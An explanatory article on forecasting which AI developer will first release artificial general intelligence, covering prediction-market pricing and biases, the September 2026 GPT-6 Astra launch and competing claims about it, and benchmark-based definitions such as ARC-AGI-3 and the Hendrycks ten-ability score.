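# The race to release artificial general intelligence: what counts as first, and what forecasters expect

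## The question and how forecasters put it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human mental abilities. The technology news site The Information defines it more briefly as an AI system as smart as a person. There is no agreed standard for either definition, but forecasters have asked for years which developer (a company or other body that trains leading AI models) will be first to release AGI to the public. People who agree on every fact about the industry can still answer differently, because they may disagree about what the system must be able to do, what event counts as release, which developer gets the credit, and who or what decides that all this has happened.

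### The four parts

Definitions of the required ability differ in kind as well as in strictness. Some people define AGI by tests, requiring a system to match humans across a set of mental tasks. Others define it by paid work, requiring a system to do most of the jobs people now earn a living from. Many betting contracts instead depend on a company's own statement that it has built AGI. A system could easily meet one of these standards but not another. It might pass every written test and still be unable to hold down an office job for a month, and a company might announce AGI whether or not its system could do either.

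The word "release" is just as ambiguous. A developer can show a model in a demonstration, give it to chosen organisations, sell it to paying customers, open it to everyone, or publish its weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Months can pass between these steps, and the developer that is first to one may not be first to the next. Traders in *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on the play-money market Manifold, bet on which developer will first achieve AGI and publicly reveal it. A demonstration or a peer-reviewed paper is enough, so a company could win without letting the public use its system.

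Credit is harder to assign when one organisation pays for research that another leads. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic still led the research, Anthropic would win under the Manifold rules, even if Meta supplied the money and the computers. If Stanford University built AGI with Google's funding, Stanford would win. If the two worked together and neither clearly led, Google would win, because it ranks higher in the question's order of precedence. Another author could reasonably have written the opposite rules.

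The remaining issue is who decides whether a company has reached AGI. It could be the company itself, a panel of experts, the staff of a forecasting site or the person who wrote the question. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he believed the company had reached AGI, and whether his statement settles the question depends on which judge one accepts.

### The developers

Most of the main contenders are American. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's model first and OpenAI's second that month. Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, has Gemini 4. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models in October, and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models. Chinese developers such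 as DeepSeek are some months behind the leaders but make the best open-weight models.

### How opinions and bets become a probability

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Users enter the probability they believe, or spread their probability over a range of dates, without buying or selling anything. The site scores them for accuracy once the answer is known. Its main number, the Community Prediction, is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones.

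Metaculus gives an example of how it uses the median to combine forecasts. Alex says 80 per cent and Bailey says 60, so the site shows 70. Cedar joins the next day at 20 per cent, and the figure falls to 60, the middle of the three forecasts. (A plain average would have fallen to 53.) When Bailey later withdraws, the figure drops to 50, halfway between the remaining two. The median limits how far one eccentric forecaster can move the figure, though in a group this small a single withdrawal still moves it ten points.

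According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, events that the site's forecasters give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. This good record comes from questions that have closed, but the site's main questions about when AGI will arrive are still open.

A prediction market's forecast comes from trades. The two largest markets are Kalshi, which operates under a US federal licence, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Their standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Both companies tell readers to treat the price in cents as the percentage chance of the event. Traders set the price, not the companies. A trade goes through when one trader's offer to buy Yes and another's offer to buy No add up to $1.

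Manifold works similarly, but with a play currency, mana, which users cannot exchange for cash. When no other trader has a matching offer, an automated market maker takes the other side of the trade. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, the person who creates a question also judges its outcome, and moderators overrule the creator only in exceptional cases. On Metaculus, administrators judge the outcome.

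Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain company announces AGI by a certain date, and trades at 14 cents. A buyer of 100 contracts pays $14. If the announcement comes in time, she collects $100, a profit of $86. Otherwise she loses her $14. If she puts the chance at 20 per cent, her contracts are worth $20 to her on average, so $14 is a bargain. A trader who puts the chance at 10 per cent should instead buy No at 86 cents, since each No contract is worth 90 cents to him. Purchases of Yes push the price up and purchases of No push it down until the two sides balance. Observers read a price of 14 cents as a 14 per cent chance that the company will make the announcement by the date.

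That reading is an approximation even when trading is heavy. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) recount the economist Charles Manski's result that if traders care only about expected profit, and each puts all their money on their preferred side, a price *p* can reflect an average belief anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². For a price of 14 cents, that range is 2 to 26 per cent. Other economists have shown that the price equals the average belief if traders are cautious in a way that maximises the logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs are spread evenly around the middle. Nobody can check which set of assumptions fits a given AGI contract.

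### Why prices on distant contracts mislead

Thin trading is the easiest problem to see. Polymarket normally shows the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. With a buyer at 10 cents and a seller at 18, it shows 14, although nobody can buy for less than 18 or sell for more than 10. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade, however old.

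AGI contracts can attract very little trading. Orrery, a site that displays Polymarket data, listed no recent trades in a contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2026, with about eight months left. But The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model once came to nearly $10 million. Small markets are normal on Kalshi too. Bürgi and colleagues excluded every contract with less than $1,000 of trading, and the median stake across the rest was only $8,982.

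Fees matter less. In a filing with its regulator, Kalshi gave its general fee per contract as 7 per cent of the price times one minus the price, with the price in dollars. At 14 cents that is 0.07 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.84 cents. The fee for 100 contracts rounds up to 85 cents, so a buyer needs a nearly 15 per cent chance of winning to break even. The trading guide 0xinsider lists charges from February 2026 that fit the same formula. Polymarket charges a small fee on some markets and none on others.

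A larger problem is that traders' money is locked up until a contract settles, which can take years for AGI contracts. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe market prices as "discounted probabilities", meaning the chance of the event multiplied by a factor that shrinks as settlement gets further away. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The No side traded at around 96 cents for months because traders wanted about 4 per cent for tying up their money for most of a year, not because they thought the Second Coming had a 4 per cent chance.

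The same arithmetic distorts the price of the 14-cent contract more. Suppose traders can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, and ignore fees. If the contract has one year to run, buying Yes makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 14.6 per cent, and buying No only for someone who puts it below 10.6 per cent. Anyone in between does better to stay out. With three years to run, that range widens to between about 3 and 16 per cent, mostly downwards because buying No ties up six times as much money as buying Yes. The price could therefore stay at 14 cents even if most informed people thought the chance was 5 or 10 per cent.

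Real markets do show this bias. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably accurate close to expiry but biased for distant events, too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found the same bias towards 50 per cent in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. If Le's average correction for Kalshi trades made more than a month before closing applied here, a price of 14 cents would mean a chance of about 8 per cent. However, Le did not measure AI as a separate category, and the correction varies a good deal between subjects.

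Delay cannot fully explain why cheap contracts are poor value, because they remain so just before trading ends. When Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the final ten days of trading on Kalshi, they found that buyers of contracts at under 10 cents still lost more than 60 per cent of their money. They attribute this to traders disagreeing with one another and slightly overrating small chances.

The size of the delay's effect is disputed. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, which should make waiting cheaper. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) tested the effects of delay and interest using language models as traders. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points Page and Clemen found among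 human traders. Paying interest removed about 83 per cent of the loss in accuracy. Simulated traders may be more rational than people, so the result is better evidence that interest helps than that delay causes little bias among human traders. A low price on a distant AGI contract probably overstates the probability traders assign to the event, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Announcements and capabilities

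Even a price with none of these faults would be a forecast only of the outcome defined in the contract. Some AGI questions are announcement questions, which depend on what a company says. The crypto wallet Solflare displays one from Kalshi under the title *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Despite the word "achieve", the contract pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and the source for the outcome is OpenAI.

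The answer to a capability question depends on what an AI system can be shown to do. On Metaculus, for instance, forecasters predict the highest score an AI system will reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. A press release about AGI would not change the answer. But capability questions are often clear because they are narrow, and a top score on one set of puzzles would not make a system AGI by most people's definition.

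Confusing the two kinds leads people to misread the odds. One trader might think OpenAI has a 40 per cent chance of building AGI by the deadline and, if it does, a 35 per cent chance of saying so in time. Another might think the company has only a 14 per cent chance of building it but would certainly announce it. If neither expects a false claim, both will pay 14 cents for the announcement contract, although they disagree widely about the technology. An observer cannot tell from the price alone which view is typical.

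The different wordings reflect four views of what the milestone is. One is that it has already passed, and that the public had access to AGI by September 2026. Another is that no claim counts until a system has matched people on tests that cover the range of human mental abilities. A third is that AGI arrives when AI can do most of what people now do for a living. The fourth is that there is no single moment of arrival, because the abilities come unevenly and gradually.

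## The view that AGI was released in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. Some people regard that launch as the public release of AGI, and there is real evidence for their view. Astra works across advanced mathematics, law, programming and office tasks. It operates a computer through the screen, as a person does, and it can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical human player. No individual has that range, and an employer would hardly doubt the general intelligence of a job applicant who did.

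### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said at a press briefing on launch day that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

His other remarks that day were less precise. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected one big moment, and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. Gizmodo quotes him predicting that people will look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the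 term no longer had the contractual force it had under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

OpenAI itself did not claim to have released AGI. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the smartest and best aligned in the world, but the main text uses "AGI" only in the name of a benchmark. The company's official X account also avoided the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Some coverage still attributed the view to the company. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI itself thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. The difference between the president's opinion and the company's statement would matter to anyone holding a contract on what OpenAI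 announces.

The launch page gives test results as evidence, and the best of them are very good. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

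Other results on the same page fit less well with a sudden arrival of AGI. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 40.9 per cent on the company's own data science tasks. Both scores are large improvements on Sol's, and OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so the low figures do not prove that a person would do better. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, is stronger evidence against a sudden arrival if general ability is what counts. At release, Astra scored 61.2 on the index, barely ahead of its predecessor Sol at 60.9 and behind Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Fable 5.1, at 65.7.

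### Jensen Huang's declaration

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without Brockman's hedges. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, congratulating the OpenAI team. The full post, reproduced in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, also mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used to train Astra and another 400,000 "coming online next", but it does not define AGI.

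Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web pointed out that Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre campus there and Nvidia had sold the chips for it. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang could still be right, but because of these business ties his statement adds little to the evidence.

Huang has accepted at least two definitions in the past, and the September claim can be checked against both. Under one, AGI is a system that passes professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields with top-tier scores. Astra probably meets this definition. It scored 96.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But Sol had scored 94.6 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3, so models were doing about as well on such tests before Astra came out.

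The other definition came up in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how soon AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Fortune, 2026), and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang did not mention this benchmark in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, has done it. AGI therefore arrived before September by the exam standard, but nobody has yet shown that AI meets the company standard.

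### Astra and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence that something changed with Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation. It follows ARC-AGI-2, the visual puzzles that Metaculus users make forecasts about, but replaces still pictures with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize builds the games to require only very basic knowledge, so that a system cannot succeed by having read a great deal. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

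Efficiency here means taking fewer actions. ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If that median is 40, a system that needs 30 actions has learned the level more efficiently than the typical person who solved it. The baseline excludes people who gave up, which probably makes it harder to beat.

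ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that passes the state of the game to the model, returns its moves and carries its notes from one step to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's own harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses the history when it grows too long.

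ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's harness, effort hardly affects the score, and the lowest score is 34 points above the best score with the standard harness. Astra's ability to work out the games therefore depends heavily on whether it can retain its earlier reasoning.

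The 99.9 per cent score reasonably describes what Astra can do with the memory OpenAI designed for it, but it is a poor basis for comparison with competitors. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But human players did not have their reasoning wiped between moves, and OpenAI says that its settings match real use better and do not target this benchmark. OpenAI's launch table puts the 99.9 per cent beside 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 per cent for Sol, while the footnote about special settings covers only Astra. Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard harness is still about double the Opus figure.

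A result from August shows how much the surrounding software can contribute. According to Franzen, Nvidia reported that its AVO system, which runs AI agents over long tasks, had scored 100 per cent on all 25 of the benchmark's public games. ARC Prize's two figures for Astra come from a semi-private set, which developers cannot study in advance as they can the public games.

Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, when run at maximum effort in OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says Astra has passed human parity on this measure and calls the model a step change.

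ARC Prize does not call the model AGI. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and after Astra's result it wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that the evidence was not there yet. That seems right by ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. Learning small games quickly is one such skill, and an informative one to test, but a system could have it and still be unable to learn a job.

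### Forrester's definition from August 2025

A declaration of AGI is more convincing if the person making it wrote down the standard before seeing the model. This is the main strength of Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, because Forrester had published its definition 13 months earlier in *The Quiet Roar of Artificial General Intelligence*. Forrester too has something to gain from the news, since it sells technology research and advice to businesses, and the article closes by inviting clients to book a session on what to do next.

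Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own in many domains. To do so, it must teach itself new skills, work with people and other machines, and make its own software tools. Forrester expected AGI to develop in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. It expected the first stage to arrive between 2026 and 2030. A competent AGI would work effectively in one domain under close supervision and carry out connected tasks over days. It would detect gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them, and would use memory and self-criticism to improve its actions. Forrester says Astra has reached this stage.

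Forrester rates Astra highest on tool-building. A competent AGI only has to combine existing tools into more complex ones, but Astra wrote new ones. While playing ARC-AGI-3, it produced small software libraries that nobody had specified. In one maze game, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. The achievement is real, but Forrester's account conflates two experiments. Astra wrote these programs in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave it a place to run code. ARC Prize warns that those results reflect the model and its tools combined, and that its human players had no such help.

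Forrester says Astra only just passes on self-learning. It identified gaps in its information about a game and corrected itself during the run, but did not retain what it learned after the run ended. It also needed OpenAI's special harness to do this well.

Collaboration is the weak criterion, which Forrester calls "the thin leg". Its first stage requires only that a system clarify a person's goals through back-and-forth. Forrester says today's models already do this, though unreliably. They do not negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared understanding that colleagues have. If models before Astra could already meet this criterion, meeting it is no reason to date AGI to September.

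A bigger problem is that the definition requires autonomy and work across domains, while its first stage allows close supervision and a single domain. A system could therefore meet every requirement of "competent AGI" without being autonomous or general, and many people would refuse to call such a system AGI. Forrester also offers no evidence that Astra can keep up connected tasks for days, which is one of its requirements. It does show that Astra comes close to a modest forecast Forrester made in advance. Forrester would also call Claude Fable "competent AGI" in the right harness, so even by its account OpenAI is not clearly the only developer to have reached the first stage.

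### Earlier claims that AGI was already here

Others had announced AGI months before Astra existed. In January 2026 the writer Robin Sloan argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the important word in AGI is "general". Earlier landmark systems each had one purpose, such as playing Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). Developers trained language models for a purpose too, but the method and scale produced something that could take on almost anything people put into words. Sloan concluded that generality had been achieved, and that nobody would ever know exactly when or by which company's model.

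This is a good account of what makes language models different, but it sets no minimum level of ability. A model that wrote bad poems, contracts and code would be general in Sloan's sense. Most definitions of AGI also require a model to do these things about as well as people do.

Four academics at the University of California San Diego addressed that problem in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026. Between them, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. According to Johnson's account for the university, they require both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They argue that it would be unfair to require a machine to be free of error or to have mastered every subject, since no person meets either standard. They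 also don't require it to think as people do or to surpass them.

They set out three tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test. The first is roughly the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an ordinary conversation in which a machine passes for a person. In a test at the same university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. The four say that leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

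They answer several objections by applying them to people. They argue that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

One objection is that the comparison is based only on what people and models produce, even though engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. This matters if AGI means having a mind like ours, but much less if it means being able to do what we can do, which is how most forecasters use the term. In any case, Bergen says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

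The evidence is more open to question. Conversations and olympiad problems are short and self-contained, and success at them is better evidence of general competence in a person than in a model. An olympiad medalist can almost certainly also organize a music collection. Roytburg reports that around the time of Astra's launch, Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one anecdote about the model before Astra, but GPT-5.6 was newer than any model the *Nature* comment could have discussed.

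If Sloan or the four academics are right, the first AGI released to the public was a model earlier than Astra, perhaps from OpenAI. Their arguments support the view that the milestone has passed, but count against September 2026 as the date.

### Gary Marcus's reply and the charge of moving the goalposts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and well-known critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But in *On Progress Toward AGI*, the Physics Forums user gleem also quotes Marcus calling Astra impressive and saying that reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, an approach he had urged on the field for nearly a decade.

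This is hard to fault as a reply to Huang, whose post gave neither a definition nor an argument. It does not address Forrester or the San Diego academics, who gave both.

Forrester replies that critics like Marcus keep raising the standard for AGI. Marcus helped write a definition of AGI that requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. But when arguing about Astra, he used a list of ten feats from a bet, several of which Forrester thinks would require superintelligence. The *Nature* comment contains a similar complaint, that people demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries from machines but not from one another.

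The complaint is partly fair. One item on Marcus's list is an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could write. ARC Prize replaces its benchmark whenever models catch up. Astra has scored 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.0 per cent on the second, and the foundation is thinking about a fourth. But ARC Prize has kept the same definition of AGI while changing the test, and it said before Astra existed that beating the current one would not be enough. Marcus agreed his list with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, so he did not invent it to exclude Astra.

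Doubters can reject the claim that Astra is AGI without holding it to a superhuman standard. By Forrester's own account, Astra forgets what it has learned when a session ends and cannot adapt to a colleague over months, whereas ordinary adults can retain what they learn and adapt to the people they work with. Doubters can also cite OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the launch materials left it out.

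## The view that AGI must be shown by tests of human abilities

Neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang named a test that GPT-6 Astra could have failed but passed. People who take a stricter view want a broad set of tests of human abilities, with the pass mark fixed in advance. That way, a developer cannot pick a standard to suit its newest model, critics cannot raise the standard once a model meets it, and outsiders can check the result.

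No such test is generally accepted. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after Astra's launch, compares the model with proposals going back to Turing's and notes that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the abilities they cover. The proposals differ on which people a machine has to match and on how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

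### Levels of AGI

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed "Levels of AGI", a set of grades similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They rated systems separately on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of performance as how a system compares with people on a given task, and of generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance.

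*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the performance thresholds. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and an "Emerging" system falls below Competent. The Go program AlphaGo was a Virtuoso on the performance scale but narrow on the generality scale. The leading chatbots of 2024 were general but only Emerging.

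"Competent AGI" is a system that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills but not physical work. According to a workshop discussion in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), this level is the closest to what most people mean by AGI.

The two scales explain why a spectacular result in one field is weak evidence of AGI. But the scheme doesn't put a number on "most" or include a fixed list of tasks, so two people could grade the same system differently. It also recognises only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees.

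### The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities to test. Under its definition, an AGI must at least equal a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The paper's many co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, whom Forrester accused of abandoning this definition.

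The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one memory test are usually good at another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

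Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities and gave ten broad mental abilities equal weight. They broke each one into narrower tasks, with example questions adapted from tests for people. One question asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, and another asks which of two musical notes is higher. A system's AGI Score is its average over the ten abilities, and 100 per cent means AGI.

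| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

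Some later works, including *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), give GPT-5's score as 58 per cent. That figure appeared in an earlier version of the original paper's abstract, but the ten scores in the current version average 57 per cent.

GPT-5's worst result was in storing new memories, where it scored zero. The sample tasks are ordinary, such as recalling the name of someone the user met yesterday, recalling what is on a grocery list, or formatting a balance sheet the way the user and the model agreed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" because the user has to explain everything again in each new session.

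These scores are old by the standards of the field. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used the 2025 table. Under on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got no marks for working out unstated rules from feedback. Astra would surely gain some there, since ARC-AGI-3 tests much the same thing. It is less clear whether Astra would gain marks for memory storage. Forrester noted that it lost what it had learned about a game when the run ended, though that test used games rather than the memory tasks on this list.

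### What a 95 per cent threshold would allow

A perfect score is a strict requirement, and forecasters have considered a slightly looser one. The Manifold question *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system as AGI if it scores above 95 per cent.

Each of the ten abilities is scored out of 100, and a system must total more than 950 out of 1,000 to count as AGI. A system that scores zero in any one ability can't qualify, because its total can't exceed 900. But a system with perfect scores in nine abilities needs only 51 in the tenth. If a system is equally good at everything, it needs more than 95 in each ability.

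Associative memory, which covers learning people's names, a user's preferences and new procedures, accounts for 40 per cent of the marks for memory storage. A system with no associative memory but full marks elsewhere would score 96 per cent and pass, even though it could never learn how people in an office like things done. A system with full marks for everything except speed, where it was no better than GPT-5, would score 93 per cent and fail. Few employers would prefer the first system to the second, since GPT-5 lost most of its speed marks on tasks such as reacting to a signal and drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

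The averaging problem is that strength in one ability can hide a serious gap in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for memory storage. Its speed earns nine points out of a possible total of 100, and Reynolds asks whether a system that cannot retain new information could be called generally intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the same criticism of their own total. They write that a system could score 90 per cent and still be amnesiac, so evaluators should report all ten scores. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. Their definition largely avoids the problem because it requires 100 per cent, and a system with that score has no gaps. The objection applies fully to the 95 per cent threshold and to anyone who reads 57 per cent as "more than halfway to AGI".

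The total also depends on how psychologists divide the mind into abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a list of broad abilities that treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count it as two. If they had kept it as one, with half its marks for storage, a system with no marks for storage and full marks for everything else would score about 94 per cent instead of 90. They acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

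Changing the formula does not help much. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. It would stop an amnesiac system from passing, but it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, hiding a great deal of progress. A separate pass mark for each ability would work better, though it would require justifying ten pass marks.

### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

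Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) objected that existing tests lacked robust comparisons with human performance. One of their examples was the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which used a "well-educated adult" as its standard, although nobody had given a large group of such adults the same tests as the machines.

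Burnell and colleagues also use ten categories, but the set is different. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once.

They propose that evaluators first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The adults should have at least the equivalent of a high-school education and otherwise be representative of the population. Evaluators then work out what percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, instead of one overall score.

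Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would count as AGI. They say a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses, while one above the median in all ten is likely to perform well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Readers could use the same profile whether they think AGI means matching a typical person or matching the best.

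This is a better design than a single total, but it was only a design when they published it, and their example profiles are of imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them.

### Whom the machine has to match

Whether a model counts as AGI can depend entirely on whom it is compared with. Matuschak, a software researcher, compared GPT-4 with a typical well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks and concluded that it was already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues scored the same model at 27 per cent. Both accounts consider its lack of memory, but only Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as disqualifying.

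The standard of a "well-educated adult" is also higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. Most graduates have forgotten their calculus, and many could not describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the subject of another sample question.

Most people would not meet even a standard built from medians, so a machine that did would be more of an all-rounder than most people. If the ten DeepMind faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven.

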